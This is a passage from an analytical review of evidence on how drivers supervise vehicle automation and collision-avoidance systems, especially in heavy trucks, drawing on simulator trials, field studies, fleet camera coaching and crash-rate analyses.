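| Oncoming car turning | 1.05 s | 100 ft (31 m) | 39 mph (62 km/h) |

A driver who would have stopped just in time while driving manually would therefore hit the obstacle at 30 to 39 mph. The delays were measured in car drivers in a simulated town, so the figures for truck drivers on a highway could be higher or lower. But even half the smallest delay would turn a near miss into a collision at about 21 mph.

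Nine minutes is too short to show whether supervision gets worse over a trip. Lee and colleagues describe a 40-minute simulator experiment by Greenlee and colleagues in which drivers pressed a button when they noticed a hazard. Overall, drivers did about as well with partial automation as without it, but their performance declined faster when they used it. They increasingly pressed the button for harmless events and became worse at telling these from real hazards. Because this is a loss of sensitivity in signal detection terms, practice with realistic faults may do little to help.

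### When the system asks for help

At Level 3, the system asks the driver to take over. In *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 34 drivers in a Level 3 simulator built around a Peugeot 308. The drivers had no phone, game or other task to distract them. A tablet beside them showed the automation's state and messages about when to take control, and the car also used lights, sounds and a voice.

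The table compares the share of time drivers spent looking at each area with the share when they drove by hand. A value of 2 would mean twice the share.

| Area | Automated driving | Takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the windscreen | 1.1 (no reliable difference) | 0.8 |
| Tablet | 1.6 | about 9 |
| Speedometer | 0.3 | 1.1 (no reliable difference) |
| Central mirror | 1.6 | 3.6 |

Automation by itself didn't make these drivers look away from the road. Cai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Pipkorn and others in which drivers looked at the road 41% of the time during automated driving, compared with 75% when driving by hand. Those drivers had other things to do. The contrast suggests that automation allows people to look away, but that they do so when they have a reason, such as a phone or a film. However, the two experiments differed in other ways too.

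The takeover figures are more worrying. Drivers looked outside less when they most needed to understand the traffic, probably because the tablet was displaying instructions. Spoken instructions, or a display close to the driver's view of the road, might reduce this problem. The mirror checks are more encouraging, since a driver about to swerve needs to know what is alongside.

How long drivers need is harder to establish, because the experimenter chooses how much time to give them. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) and *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) both describe an experiment in a Delft car simulator, where drivers received a request to take over 7 seconds before they would reach a crash on the road ahead. Each driver completed nine takeovers with varying traffic and side tasks,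 and was asked afterwards how much more or less time they would have liked.

A truck travelling at 65 mph covers 667 feet in seven seconds and needs 282 feet to stop. That leaves its driver 4 seconds to look up, understand the situation and press the pedal, while a car driver would have nearly 5. If worn brakes cut the truck's deceleration to 0.4 g, the driver has 3.3 seconds.

Drivers can look back at the road quickly. Louw et al. (2016) used fog on the screen and extra tasks to cut 75 drivers off from the driving scene to different degrees. When the drivers were asked to attend to a developing event, differences in where the groups looked disappeared within a second, and the groups did not differ in whether they crashed. With the drivers split into five groups, however, the study could have detected only a large difference in crashes. As the Volvo trials showed, a driver who looks back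 at the road may still not act.

### Truck drivers on a test track

In *Haptic lane-keeping assistance for truck driving* (2020), Roozendaal, Johansson and colleagues tested shared control in a 10-metre Volvo truck on an oval track near Gothenburg. Fifteen Volvo employees with truck licences drove at 85 km/h using adaptive cruise control. The truck had only 55 cm to spare on each side of its lane.

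Each driver tried the truck with no steering help, with continuous guidance towards the lane centre, and with two kinds of edge correction. Both kinds began when the software predicted the truck would soon be more than 40 cm off centre. One pushed the wheel with a constant force until the truck was back inside that limit, and the other guided the truck until it was within 15 cm of the centre. During one lap with each arrangement, drivers also had to find the largest of many circles on a tablet.

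Without assistance, distracted drivers left their lane an average of 1.02 times per section of the track. All three systems cut this by about two-thirds, to between 0.33 and 0.38. When drivers weren't distracted, the systems kept the truck closer to the centre but didn't reliably reduce lane departures, which were already less common.

Earlier simulator studies had found that continuous guidance kept vehicles in their lanes better than edge correction, but Roozendaal and colleagues found no clear difference. With 15 drivers, they could have missed a small one. Drivers preferred continuous guidance, which eight ranked first, and many disliked the sudden constant push. Seven complained that continuous guidance didn't allow for where they liked to position the truck. Drivers tended to keep about 20 cm to the right of centre, so a system that steers towards the exact middle would pull gently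 against them for a whole shift.

This is good evidence that steering assistance helps a distracted truck driver who is still holding the wheel. It is also a small test of whether drivers take more risks when they have the assistance. The drivers completed about as many tablet tasks with it as without it, so there was no sign that they paid less attention to the road. However, each lap took less than five minutes, and the assistance never failed, unlike the automation in the HALC simulator trial.

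### Swapping driver and backup

In theory, drivers are more attentive when automation backs them up than when they supervise it. Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues (2020), in *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control*, tested this with 91 students in a desktop simulator. Some supervised partial automation, either hands-on or hands-off. Others drove manually, with or without a backup system that could take over the steering and slow the car if an eye tracker detected that they had looked away for too long. Everyone also had to remember numbers displayed on a laptop to one side. The drive lasted less than three minutes and included a fallen tree and then a stalled motorcycle, neither of which the automation could detect.

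Supervising drivers looked away and failed to respond to the obstacles more often than those who drove themselves, with or without backup. The backup also improved lane keeping compared with ordinary driving. These results support the theory, at least for young drivers with a demanding distraction.

The best version of the backup stepped in only if the driver was looking away and the car was about to leave the road or hit something. Drivers liked this much better than a system that took over whenever they looked away, and it was no less safe. Some participants didn't know they had a backup. Cabrall and colleagues hoped this would prevent overreliance, and they found no appreciable drawbacks. But the backup would be hard to keep secret from a truck driver for long, and a driver who doesn't know about a system can't recognise when it is wrong.

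Keeping a hand on the wheel helped the supervising students respond, but it didn't help the drivers in the Volvo trials, perhaps because they were already watching the road while the students were busy with a laptop. Holding the wheel might help more with steering faults than with obstacles, but that wouldn't explain the difference, since both experiments used stationary obstacles. Lee and colleagues also cite work by Hussain and colleagues in which drivers reacted faster to silent failures with their hands on the wheel. Overall, the experiments support keeping a hand on the wheel but don't show that it is enough.

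Whereas George and colleagues tested drivers who were right when the system was wrong, Marcano, Tango and colleagues (2022), in *Can Shared Control Improve Overtaking Performance?*, tested a system that resists when the driver tries something dangerous. Thirteen people in a car simulator repeatedly approached a slow truck on a two-way road, with oncoming vehicles at different distances. They used conventional partial automation for about 10 minutes and shared control for about another 10.

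Marcano and colleagues found shared control safer than a conventional system for overtaking, and participants preferred it. The conventional system switched off when the driver turned the wheel firmly, leaving them to overtake without help. The shared-control system gave way only if the driver could see far enough and had enough time to pass. Otherwise, it pushed the wheel back with a force that increased with the risk of a collision and could exceed the driver's own.

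The trial doesn't show that shared steering alone produced the benefit, because the shared-control car also had a display that advised drivers about overtaking, and its automation switched back on by itself. A conventional system with a good warning about oncoming traffic might have achieved part of the improvement. The researchers had also told participants to cover as much distance as they could without crashing, which encouraged the risky overtaking that the system was designed to stop.

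A system that can overpower the driver makes responsibility harder to assign. If it wrongly blocks a swerve around a pedestrian, the driver may have seen the danger and chosen correctly but been unable to act. A truck's system would need to be very reliable before anyone gave it that much force.

### Rare failures and real danger

In most of these experiments, the researchers decided when the automation was on. Halin, Van Droogenbroeck and Devue (2025), in *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control*, let 29 drivers in a car simulator choose when to use adaptive cruise control. The drivers used it less in complex traffic, which suggests that people don't hand over control whenever they can. Mental arithmetic had no significant effect on how much they used it. Drivers may therefore be better at adjusting to a difficult road than to their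 own distraction.

Staged failures can make supervision look either better or worse than it would be on the road. Participants know they are in an experiment and may watch more carefully than on an ordinary working day. But the Volvo car neither warned the drivers nor braked, while a modern truck may have emergency braking that would have detected the obstacle. If that system were independent of the cruise control, some of the 21 crashes might have been milder or been avoided.

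A simulator also removes the danger that is supposed to motivate a responsible driver. George and colleagues acknowledge that people may take more risks when nobody can get hurt. The Volvo trials used a real car but a soft obstacle. Neither kind of experiment can test whether the fear of killing someone, or of losing a commercial licence, keeps a truck driver alert.

A session of 30 or 40 minutes also cannot reproduce months of driving in which nothing goes wrong. Roozendaal and colleagues warn that overreliance and loss of skill might appear only with longer use. A driver who has supervised the same truck for a year may know its weaknesses better than any participant in these experiments, but may also have stopped expecting it to fail.

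Comparing rates of rare errors takes very large experiments. Suppose supervising drivers miss 1% of the system's failures with one design and 2% with another. The second design is twice as dangerous, but researchers would need about 2,300 drivers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Each driver would face only one failure, because after the first they would expect another.

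## What drivers do and report on the road

Researchers who put cameras and recorders in working vehicles can watch drivers for months, with real loads and deadlines and no staged failures, but they cannot control who uses a system or when. Most of these studies also have no comparison group, so they show how people drive with a system but rarely whether they would have driven worse without it.

### When car drivers take over

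Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 clips from 364 drivers. Each clip covers the ten seconds before and after partial automation switched off. Many of the clips came from volunteers who use openpilot, software that can either drive a car or record while the manufacturer's system drives. The manufacturer's system was driving in about two-thirds of the clips.

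In 60% of the clips, the driver was turning, changing lanes or stopping for a light or sign, so the takeover was a routine part of the trip. Wang and Zhou focused on 6,206 others, in which the car was keeping its lane or following traffic. When drivers braked or steered, they started before the automation switched off in 66% of cases, as supervising drivers are supposed to. The lead was typically less than a tenth of a second.

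In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still gaining on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 79% of those, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before it.

That sounds worse than it is, because time to collision can keep falling even when the driver is braking hard enough. It changes at this rate:

change per second = (gap × relative deceleration ÷ closing speed²) − 1

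Suppose a car is 40 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second, so the time to collision is 4 seconds. The driver can avoid a crash by slowing at a little over 1.25 metres per second squared, relative to the car ahead, but the time to collision will still fall at first unless the driver brakes at least twice that hard.

Wang and Zhou also reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers, identified by signs such as a very short time to collision or violent steering. In 43% the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead, in 11% another vehicle had cut in suddenly, and in 16% the road curved sharply. In 97 of the 323 rapid-closing cases, a vehicle visible on the video was missing from the recorded sensor data, appeared there late or didn't match it. The recordings can't show whether the system driving the car had made the same mistake.

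In 17% of the rapid-closing cases, the driver braked at more than 5 metres per second squared. That is about 0.5 g, the deceleration assumed earlier for a loaded truck braking hard. A truck driver who intervened as late might not have been able to slow down enough.

To investigate why drivers take over, Wang and Zhou modeled how people brake after a takeover and used the model to estimate how a person would have driven in the second before it. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing on the vehicle ahead faster, relative to the gap, than the model predicted. This suggests that drivers take over when the system brakes later than they would, although including this difference improved the prediction of takeovers only slightly.

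These drivers were clearly supervising. But the collection contains only moments when the automation switched off, so it can't show how often a driver should have intervened and didn't. It also gives no rate of takeovers per mile. People who volunteer their driving logs for research probably know more about the system's limits than most drivers.

The clips also don't show how attention changes over weeks of use. Mueller cites 2021 research by Reagan and colleagues on drivers disengaging as the car handles more of the driving, and notes that some ways of getting their attention back work better than others. A driver who gets repeated reminders may learn to watch the road, or may learn how long they can look away before the next one. Either could lead to fewer reminders in the second month, so researchers need to record where drivers look as well as how often the alert sounds.

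### Three million miles in trucks

The most detailed field evidence from heavy vehicles concerns warnings and emergency braking. *Field Study of Heavy-Vehicle Crash Avoidance Systems* (Grove, Atwood and colleagues, 2016) recorded 169 drivers in 150 tractor-trailers from seven US companies over more than 3 million miles of ordinary freight work. Each truck had one of two radar-based systems, OnGuard or Wingman Advanced. The researchers labelled them A and B to hide which manufacturer's system produced which results.

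Researchers watched video of every emergency braking event and urgent collision warning, plus samples of the other alerts, and sorted them by whether the driver had needed to act. Lane alerts counted as needing action if the truck had left its lane unintentionally.

| Activation | System | Number reviewed | Driver needed to act | Real vehicle, object or marking, but no need to act | Wrong or nonexistent target |
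|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | A | 234 | 31% | 68% | 0.4% |
| | B | 30 | 60% | 13% | 27% |
| Urgent collision warning | A | 1,424 | 9% | 87% | 4% |
| | B | 538 | 15% | 70% | 15% |
| Following-distance alert | A | 903 | 0.6% | 97% | 3% |
| | B | 905 | 0.1% | 99% | 0.7% |
| Stationary-object alert | A | 227 | 0 | 2% | 98% |
| | B | 227 | 0 | 3% | 97% |
| Lane-departure warning | A | 760 | 22% | 76% | 2% |
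| | B | 752 | 34% | 65% | 1% |

Grove and colleagues call only the activations in the last column "false". If any warning or braking without a real hazard is false, the last two columns both count, and more than two-thirds of system A's emergency braking activations were false, compared with 40% of system B's.

The narrower definition is also misleading about which system was more of a nuisance. When system B braked for a wrong target, it did so for an average of 0.29 seconds, and the truck lost less than 3 mph. When system A braked for a real vehicle that posed no immediate danger, the truck typically lost at least 6 mph, which was probably worse for a driver following close behind.

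Emergency braking of any kind was rare. System A braked about once in 165 hours of driving and system B about once in 390. Grove and colleagues instead averaged the drivers' individual rates, which gives about once in 100 hours for both systems. System B braked for a wrong target eight times in about 11,800 hours, and system A did so once in 38,600. Someone who drives 2,000 hours a year would experience this once every nine months with B and once every 19 years with A, though the figure for A rests on a single event.

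The milder alerts were far more common. Drivers with system B heard an average of 14.5 lane-departure warnings an hour, or about 160 in an 11-hour shift. About two-thirds came when the driver crossed the line on purpose without signalling, and using the turn signal could have prevented many of them. Drivers with system A got about two and a half stationary-object alerts per shift, nearly all of them false and often triggered by an overhead structure or an object beside a curve. Grove and colleagues judged the systems generally reliable because most activations had a genuine cause, though a driver at the end of a long shift could reasonably disagree.

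The researchers reviewed only the systems' activations, so the table shows how many were useful but not how many hazards the systems missed.

### Were the drivers watching?

The system began emergency braking in about 90 situations that needed action. The driver was looking at the road in 97% of them, and many drivers were already braking. The driver was looking elsewhere in roughly three, or about once per million miles.

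In 99% of these situations, at least one other alert had come within the previous five seconds, and that earlier alert may have made some drivers look up. Grove and colleagues had no comparison group of similar trucks that recorded the alerts without sounding them, so they could not tell whether drivers hardly need the system or were responding to it.

One driver accounted for 64 of system A's 234 emergency braking events, while nearly half of the drivers with that system had none. A fleet manager should therefore find out whether a driver with many events drives a difficult route, has a faulty sensor or tends to follow too closely.

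Grove and colleagues also looked for signs that drivers took more risks as they got used to the technology. Average following distance at highway speeds shrank by 0.2 seconds (about 19 feet at 65 mph) over the first 20 weeks and returned to its original value over the next 20. With system B, following-distance alerts rose from 3.5 an hour in the first week to 6.2 in the eighth and then levelled off. Average speeds and braking reaction times didn't change reliably. These results are mildly reassuring, but drivers provided only about 16 weeks of usable data on average, so fewer of them contributed to the later figures. The trucks also had the systems from the start of the study, so nobody could measure how closely the drivers would have followed without the technology.

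None of the trucks had a rear-end crash of the kind these systems are meant to prevent, but three million miles is too short a distance to conclude much from that. At the 2024 national rate of 1.58 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, the expected number of fatal crashes of any type over that distance is about 0.05.

The sample probably over-represents careful drivers. The systems' suppliers helped find fleets that had recently bought them. The drivers were volunteers who received $100 a month and knew that a camera was filming their faces, so anyone who regularly texted at the wheel had good reason not to sign up.

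These trucks dated from model years 2013 to 2015, and their systems could warn about stationary objects but not brake for them, whereas newer systems can do both. Svenson (2025), in *NHTSA Heavy Vehicle Crash Avoidance Research*, described a newer federal field test with 150 drivers in 117 tractor-trailers, nearly all from model years 2018 to 2023. Over 1.89 million miles, the trucks recorded 236,665 forward activations, or about 13 per 100 miles, compared with 15 in the earlier study. Lane activations fell much more, from about 13 to 2 per 100 miles, even though only half of the earlier trucks had lane warnings. These totals can't show whether the newer systems make fewer mistakes, because the two studies may not have counted activations in the same way and Svenson didn't separate useful activations from false ones.

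### Cab video and coaching

Many fleets also install cameras that save a short clip of the driver and the road when the truck brakes or swerves hard. A supervisor can then go through the clip with the driver, so a second person checks the driving, though only after the event.

A US government trial separated the effect of the alert from that of the coaching. Most of the researchers were from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health. *Evaluation of an in-vehicle monitoring system (IVMS) to reduce risky driving behaviors* (Bell, Taylor and colleagues, 2016) followed 315 vehicles at 20 sites from 2012 to 2014. About half were box trucks making local deliveries, and the rest were pickups serving oil and gas sites.

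After a period without feedback, some sites used only a light in the cab, which flashed yellow or red when the driver braked, accelerated or swerved too sharply. Others used the light and weekly coaching from a supervisor, who aimed to meet every driver with a serious clip that week. The two groups then swapped. A control group had neither the light nor coaching, and in the final period no group had either. Everyone, including the control group, saw a weekly chart of their site's overall performance.

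The researchers randomly selected one clip per vehicle per day and compared how often the clips showed seriously risky driving, such as texting. The odds ratios in the table compare one group's change from the starting period with another's. A ratio below 1 means the treatment named first did better.

| Comparison | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Light alone vs control | 0.86 | 0.51–1.43 |
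| Light and coaching vs control | 0.52 | 0.33–0.82 |
| Light and coaching vs light alone | 0.61 | 0.43–0.86 |
| After all feedback ended vs control | 0.27 | 0.12–0.60 |

For example, if 10% of clips would otherwise have shown seriously risky driving, an odds ratio of 0.52 would mean that about 5.5% did. The light clearly worked better with coaching than without it. The result for the light alone is too imprecise to rule out a benefit, since the true effect could have been anything from halving the odds to raising them by 43%.

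Applying this result to forward collision warnings would be a mistake, because the light came on after drivers had already done something abrupt, while a collision warning comes on when they may still be able to avoid the danger. Bell and colleagues also never tested coaching without the light, so they measured only the effect of adding coaching to an alert.

The trial has other weaknesses. The camera vendor's staff scored the clips, and the researchers left collisions out of the analysis. The truck company's seven sites weren't assigned to groups at random, unlike the oil and gas sites. The camera recorded only when something triggered it, so a driver who used a phone while driving smoothly might never appear in the data. Even so, the control group makes the trial much stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison. Risky driving fell in that group too, so without it the researchers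 would have credited the whole improvement to the feedback.

Other trials in truck fleets also found that risky driving fell, but they had no control group. Bell and colleagues describe a four-month trial by Hickman and Hanowski in which risky driving by long-haul truckers fell by 37% at one company and 52% at another after lights and coaching began.

Heavy Duty Trucking's *Effectiveness of In-Cab Coaching for Trucking Fleets* (2022) gives results for two of the seven fleets in a Virginia Tech study of 354 drivers. Drivers had one month without feedback, nine months of monitoring and coaching, and two months after the researchers withdrew the system. In one fleet, serious events fell by 64% during the coaching and were 73% below the starting level after it ended. In the other, they fell by 37% during the coaching and were 69% below the starting level afterward. Coaching within a week of an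 event worked better than sporadic coaching.

The larger drop after coaching ended is odd, because good habits may last but there is little reason to expect them to improve as soon as supervision stops. An unusually bad first month would make every later month look better, including the last two. Bell and colleagues found a similar pattern even relative to their control group, which makes a lasting benefit more plausible. But that group had only five sites, so changes at one or two of them could have affected the comparison.

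### What camera vendors report

Vendors have far more data than any of these researchers, and a reason to present it favourably. FreightWaves quotes one camera vendor as saying that its customers had 57% fewer accidents within four months of installing its cameras. The article mentions no comparison group, and such a figure can be too high if fleets buy cameras after an unusually bad period. Suppose a fleet averages 10 crashes every four months and buys cameras after having 16 in four months. If the next four months are average, crashes fall by 38% even if the cameras do nothing. Fleets may also hire a new safety manager or dismiss their worst drivers when they buy cameras.

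According to CCJ's *Lytx report*, which covers figures from the camera company Lytx, the overall collision rate among the commercial drivers in its data rose by 9.32% in 2024 and 4.53% in 2025, although severe collisions fell in 2025. Neither these figures nor the 57% figure comes with a comparison to similar drivers without cameras over the same period, so they don't show whether cameras make drivers worse or prevent most accidents.

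### What truck drivers say

Truck drivers describe many of the errors that Grove and colleagues saw on video. Elmer Bontrager, a driver from Kentucky, told FreightWaves that the truck might brake for a weigh station sign that applied only when a light was red. It could also mistake cracks in the road for lane markings, or a trash can beside a curving street for a car. Benjamin Reed, who drives for a family-owned fleet in Wisconsin, called the systems "quirky, unreliable, and unpredictable" whoever made them.

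These accounts are good evidence of the kinds of mistakes drivers encounter, but not of how often those mistakes happen. People remember a truck braking for a trash can much better than the thousands of miles in which nothing happened. Journalists are also more likely to hear from drivers with strong opinions.

Formal complaints, by contrast, undercount unexpected braking because most drivers never file one. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) lists 347 reports of it among an estimated 250,000 Daimler trucks. If each truck ran 2,000 hours a year and braked for wrong targets as rarely as system A did, there would be about 13,000 such events annually. Most would probably be too brief for anyone to report. This isn't an estimate for Daimler, because the systems differ and system A's rate is very uncertain, but it shows how little a count of complaints reveals about frequency.

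The safety managers in the field study were generally more positive than the drivers FreightWaves quoted. At the start of the study, none of the seven managers disagreed that the technology makes drivers safer, but all agreed to some degree that false alerts affect drivers badly. They were divided over emergency braking, and those with doubts worried about false activations on winter roads. Grove and colleagues didn't survey drivers, so the study doesn't show whether drivers shared their managers' confidence.

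Drivers also object to monitoring. Reed said the owner of the Wisconsin fleet met "fierce resistance" at the mere mention of driver-facing cameras, and that the general view was that drivers would leave together if the cameras were installed. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association argued to regulators that onboard monitoring can distract drivers and penalise them for defensive manoeuvres, Heavy Duty Trucking reported.

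In the field study, activations that needed a response most often followed something the vehicle ahead had done, such as braking, turning or merging. A truck driver who brakes hard for a car that cuts in has made the right defensive manoeuvre, but a device that reacts only to sharp movement will flag it as risky. A supervisor who watches the video can see the car, which may be one reason coaching worked better than the light. The risk of flagging correct driving is also a good argument against disciplining drivers on trigger counts alone.

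### What drivers believe and what they switch off

Some drivers have the opposite problem and trust the technology too much. Mueller reports that regular users of partial automation in cars often have a false sense of security about what it can do. Experience alone evidently doesn't correct this. Bontrager worried about the same effect in trucks, saying that a driver has less need to focus as the technology does more. Surveys can reveal a mistaken belief, but researchers have to observe drivers to find out whether those who hold it look away more.

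Observation is also the better way to find out which systems people use. Mueller describes a study of more than 2,000 cars that arrived at six automakers' dealerships in 2023. Emergency braking was on in 93% of them. Among cars that had lane-departure warning without steering correction, the warning was on in only 57%. Among cars that had both, 76% had both on and another 11% had only the warning on.

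The difference fits the theory that frequent, needless alerts make people stop using a system, since emergency braking rarely activates and lane warnings can sound many times an hour. The design of the alert matters too. In a similar study from 2016, drivers were more likely to leave lane systems on if they vibrated than if they beeped.

A check at a dealership shows only whether a system is on at that moment. If the system comes back on whenever the engine starts, the check will miss owners who turn it off on every trip. Owners who take their cars to a dealership may also differ from those who don't.

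The 93% figure is an even less certain guide to trucks. Many truck drivers use a vehicle their employer chose, and the employer may decide which functions they can turn off. A system may therefore stay on even if the driver doesn't trust it. Some trucks don't have the technology. FMCSA (2020) outlined a way to get emergency braking onto 90% of new heavy-duty trucks voluntarily, but saw no feasible way to reach that level for medium-duty trucks, which still faced technical barriers.

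## What crash and insurance records show about driver assistance

The trucks in Grove and colleagues' field study drove too few miles to show whether warnings and emergency braking prevent crashes. Crash records cover billions of miles, so researchers can compare the crash rates of vehicles with and without a system. But researchers don't choose which vehicles have it, so part of any difference may come from the drivers, the roads or other equipment on the vehicle.

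### Warnings and emergency braking in large trucks

The main truck study is Teoh's *Effectiveness of front crash prevention systems in reducing large truck real-world crash rates* (2021). Teoh used data on about 25,000 trucks of at least 33,000 pounds from 62 carriers, collected by SmartDrive, which puts cameras in fleet vehicles. From 2017 to 2019, the trucks traveled more than 2 billion miles and had about 2,000 crashes serious enough to report to the police. The study covered only interstates and other limited-access highways, which vehicles enter and leave by ramps.

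Teoh compared trucks with forward collision warning alone, trucks with automatic emergency braking (usually with a warning too), and trucks with neither. The table shows how the first two groups differed from the third.

| | Warning alone | Emergency braking |
|---|---|---|
| All crashes per mile | 22% fewer | 12% fewer |
| Rear-end crashes per mile | 44% fewer | 41% fewer |
| Other crashes per mile (calculated) | 19% fewer | 8% fewer |
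| Rear-end crashes in which the system had intervened | 31% | 43% |

In *Study shows front crash prevention works for large trucks too* (2020), IIHS called it unexpected that warning-only systems and automatic braking had similar effects on trucks' rear-end crashes. In cars, warnings alone cut rear-end crashes by 27%, and automatic braking cut them by 50%. A system that warns and then brakes should do at least as well as one that only warns, unless its warnings are worse or drivers rely on it too much.

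The trucks with warnings alone did slightly better, but this doesn't prove that warnings work better than braking, partly because there were few rear-end crashes. Andrew King, an analyst at the research foundation of the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, points out in Land Line's *Can front crash prevention systems reduce truck rear-end crashes?* that trucks rear-ended another vehicle in only 11% of the crashes. That is about 220 crashes across three groups of trucks. If they were split evenly, the true rear-end rate with braking could plausibly be anywhere from 24% lower to 46% higher than with warnings alone.

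The trucks with warnings also had 19% fewer crashes of other kinds, assuming that 11% of the crashes of trucks with neither system were rear-end crashes (third row of the table). Neither system is designed to prevent most of these other crashes, so the drop suggests that the trucks with warnings had safer drivers, easier routes or other useful equipment. Relative to each group's other crashes, rear-end crashes were 31% lower with warnings and 36% lower with braking. This puts braking slightly ahead, so the order of the two systems depends on how the comparison is made. The adjustment may go too far, because Teoh suspected that some trucks also had technology that prevents sideswipes and road departures.

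Teoh compared trucks within the same carrier, which prevents a careful company's good record from being credited to its equipment. The comparison doesn't correct for a company giving its newest trucks to its most experienced drivers. The drivers' association complained that the study lacked information on drivers, weather and length of haul. IIHS suggested that the particular systems each carrier used might explain the similar results.

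### What the warnings suggest about the driver

If warnings alone caused even half of the 44% reduction, drivers prevented many crashes after being warned. This fits the field study, in which drivers were nearly always looking at the road when emergency braking began in a situation that needed it. Many truck drivers may need only a warning, with automatic braking helping the few who don't respond.

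Land Line objects that the system gave a warning in only 31% of the rear-end crashes, but that figure leaves out the crashes that drivers avoided. If warnings prevented 44 of every 100 rear-end crashes that would otherwise have happened, 56 remained, and the system had warned the driver in about 17 of those. It therefore gave a warning in 61 of the 100 cases, and drivers avoided a crash in 72% of those 61. This calculation assumes that the warnings caused the whole reduction. Even so, the system gave no warning in 39 cases, so a driver who waited for one would often have reacted too late.

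The drivers in this study also knew that a camera was recording them. In the trial by Bell and colleagues, an in-cab light worked better when a supervisor coached the drivers. Collision warnings may likewise work less well in fleets where nobody reviews the video.

In crashes that still happened, Teoh found that trucks lost more than half their speed on average between the intervention and the impact. Halving the speed removes three-quarters of the kinetic energy. Land Line reports that the figure for warnings comes from only five crashes. Not all of the slowing can be attributed to the systems, because drivers without either system also brake before impact, and their trucks have no alert from which to measure a comparable change.

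In FleetOwner's *Front-crash prevention technology reduces severe truck crashes* (2020), Teoh estimates that these systems are relevant to 20,000 to 30,000 large-truck crashes a year. A 41% reduction would prevent roughly 8,000 to 12,000 of them, if the highway results held on other roads and no truck had the technology yet. The effect on deaths would be smaller, because only 119 of the 4,136 people killed in large-truck crashes in 2018 died when a truck rear-ended a passenger vehicle, according to IIHS. The same reduction would save about 50 of them, plus anyone who survived a remaining crash because the truck hit more slowly.

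Nobody appears to have published a newer crash-rate study of trucks with these systems. Mueller's overview includes news from December 2026, but the only truck crash-rate study it cites is Teoh's. Many newer trucks can brake for stationary vehicles and pedestrians, so the 2017–19 results may understate what current systems can do. A comparison would be difficult in Europe because the EU has required emergency braking on most new heavy trucks since 2013, leaving few similar trucks without it.

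### Emergency braking in cars

Much more evidence is available for cars. *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) matched equipment records for 98 million passenger vehicles with police reports from 16 states and estimated that emergency braking cut rear-end crashes by 49%. The study came from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), which brings together carmakers and NHTSA.

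They didn't know how far each car had travelled, so they used crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind as a stand-in for exposure to traffic:

reduction = 1 − (striking ÷ struck, with the system) ÷ (striking ÷ struck, without it)

Suppose cars without emergency braking hit the vehicle ahead 80 times for every 100 times another vehicle hits them from behind. If the figure is 41 for cars with emergency braking, the reduction is 49%. The researchers also adjusted for factors such as the driver's age, the weather and the speed limit.

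The method assumes that a car's own emergency braking doesn't affect how often other vehicles run into it. Sudden braking could cause more of these crashes, which would make the system look more effective than it is. If it increased them by 5%, the true reduction in crashes into the vehicle ahead would be 46%, which wouldn't change the conclusion.

The estimated benefit of emergency braking rose from 46% for model years 2015–17 to 52% for 2021–23. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) reports a 55% reduction in crashes with at least a moderate injury and a 42% reduction in those with a serious or fatal one. The most severe crashes often involve high speeds or impaired drivers, which may be why emergency braking prevents a smaller share of them. The benefit was also lower in bad weather and in vehicles sold to fleets.

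The University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI, 2026) used a similar method on about 12 million General Motors vehicles and found 57% fewer rear-end injury crashes. This supports the PARTS estimate but isn't fully independent of it, since General Motors also supplied data to PARTS. The estimates for pedestrians agree much less. UMTRI found 35% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, while PARTS found about 9% fewer crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and others outside a vehicle.

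None of the PARTS vehicles was rated at 10,000 pounds or more, so the exact percentages don't apply to heavy trucks. Among the cars and pickups, the heavier ones benefited less. But Teoh's 41% came from different vehicles, roads and methods, which makes it more likely that emergency braking prevents a large share of rear-end crashes by trucks.

### Why the Nissan results don't show that partial automation works

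Cars with partial automation nearly always have emergency braking too, so researchers need to isolate what continuous steering and speed control add. *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) compared Nissan Rogues of model years 2017–19 in 17 states. Some had ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's partial automation, while others had only systems that intervene momentarily, such as emergency braking or lane-departure prevention. The table shows how much lower the crash rates per mile were with ProPILOT, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

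| Crash type | Limited-access highways | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 26% (0 to 45%) | 43% (20% to 59%) |
| Lane departure | 25% (0 to 44%) | 31% (7% to 49%) |

The column for slow local roads weakens the apparently good evidence in the highway column that ProPILOT prevents crashes. Drivers seldom use partial automation on slow local roads, and below 37 mph ProPILOT can centre the car only when it is following another vehicle.

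A system like this can prevent crashes only while it is on. If the risk is otherwise the same with it on and off:

overall reduction = share of driving with the system on × reduction while it is on

Even if ProPILOT prevented every rear-end crash while in use, drivers would have to use it for at least 43% of their driving on slow roads to cut those crashes there by 43%. If they used it for 5%, it could account for at most 5 of the 43 percentage points, and something else about the cars or their owners would have to explain the rest. The same people drive the same cars on highways, so the same factor could also explain the 26% reduction there, even if ProPILOT had no effect.

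Even the highway figure may be too large for the system to have caused. Cicchino cites a field test in which drivers used Volvo's partial automation for an average of 8% to 20% of their miles on limited-access roads, depending on the version. If Rogue owners used ProPILOT for 20% of their highway driving, even a perfect system would have prevented only about 20% of their highway crashes, unless they used it mainly where the risk was highest.

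According to IIHS (2024), Rogues with ProPILOT were more likely to have better headlights, which cut single-vehicle crashes at night by about 15%. On dark highways, lane-departure crashes were 43% less frequent with ProPILOT. Headlights alone probably don't explain a difference that large, or the rear-end results. People who pay for an optional driver-assistance package may also be more careful drivers.

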